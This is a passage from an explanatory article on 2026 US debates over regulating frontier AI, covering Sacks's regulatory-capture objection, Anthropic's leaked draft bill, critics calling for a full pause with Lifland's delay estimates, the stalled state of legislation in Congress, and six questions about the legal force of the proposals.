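David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation for their own benefit. He argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. In August he dismissed an earlier call for regulation as "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected regulation to cause long waits for approval and put the US at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same limits.

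Sacks is right that audits cost a small company proportionately more. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by covering only the largest developers, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, and a law that covered them would bring the problem back. His point about China is a better argument for an international agreement than for no domestic rules, though it makes a long unilateral delay less attractive.

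Anthropic's own draft bill gave legislators another reason for caution. Politico obtained a confidential copy in October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. Congress can use a company's proposals without adopting its wording, since a company that sincerely wants regulation may still draft it in its own favour.

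### Those who want a full halt

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that Amodei would only slow the car a little, although the driver needs to stop. He considers a 14-day wait so inadequate that it is barely worth discussing.

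Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave median estimates of the delays, with wide uncertainty. He generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
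| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

Lifland wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further and would try to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer it as an illustration.

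Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is largely about how much time is needed. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the danger very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably unavoidable.

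If Lifland is right about how much time is needed, Amodei's waiting period would be far too short. But a longer pause would need the same evaluators, logs and power to block a model. Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment partly because it lets a developer practise.

### The state of legislation in Congress

Congress had enacted none of this by early December. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought no new laws and no real enforcement. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had already described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington.

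The most developed federal proposal is the Obernolte-Trahan draft from June. It would preempt state AI laws and, according to Parameter, require developers to have strategies for reducing risk. Senator Ted Cruz has also said he intends to advance AI legislation. Neither plan is known to include a waiting period.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress normally passes this bill every year, so it is a good way to pass measures that might fail alone, but the exemption had not become law. Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, three bills that are meant to slow China's progress and would not slow American developers.

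*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills and foreign laws repeatedly require safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment. Congress could put these requirements into a modest federal law without limiting the pace of AI development.

### The six questions

1. **Source of the duty.** There is none yet. Amodei's outline would become binding as a statute, and a deal with China as a treaty. The July letter and the September call would create no duty even if everyone agreed with them.
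2. **Precision.** A 60-day wait is easy to measure, but "significantly greater capabilities" and "unacceptable risk" are not. The leaders' call is too general for anyone to breach.
3. **Who decides.** Under Amodei's outline, a government agency could block a model, with help from licensed testers and embedded evaluators. For now, Anthropic judges its own 14-day wait.
4. **Consequences.** The proposals include orders to stop and, in Anthropic's June version, penalties tied to revenue. A company that abandons its present promises faces only criticism.
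5. **Leaving or rewriting.** Anthropic can end its experiment whenever it likes. A developer could not leave a federal statute alone, although it might move some of its work abroad. A state could leave a treaty on whatever terms the treaty set.
6. **Protection.** A statute could assure developers that their American rivals are bound, and could keep inspected material secret. An antitrust exemption would protect them if they agreed limits among themselves, but Congress has not granted one. Amodei's plan would leave them liable for harm they cause through carelessness.
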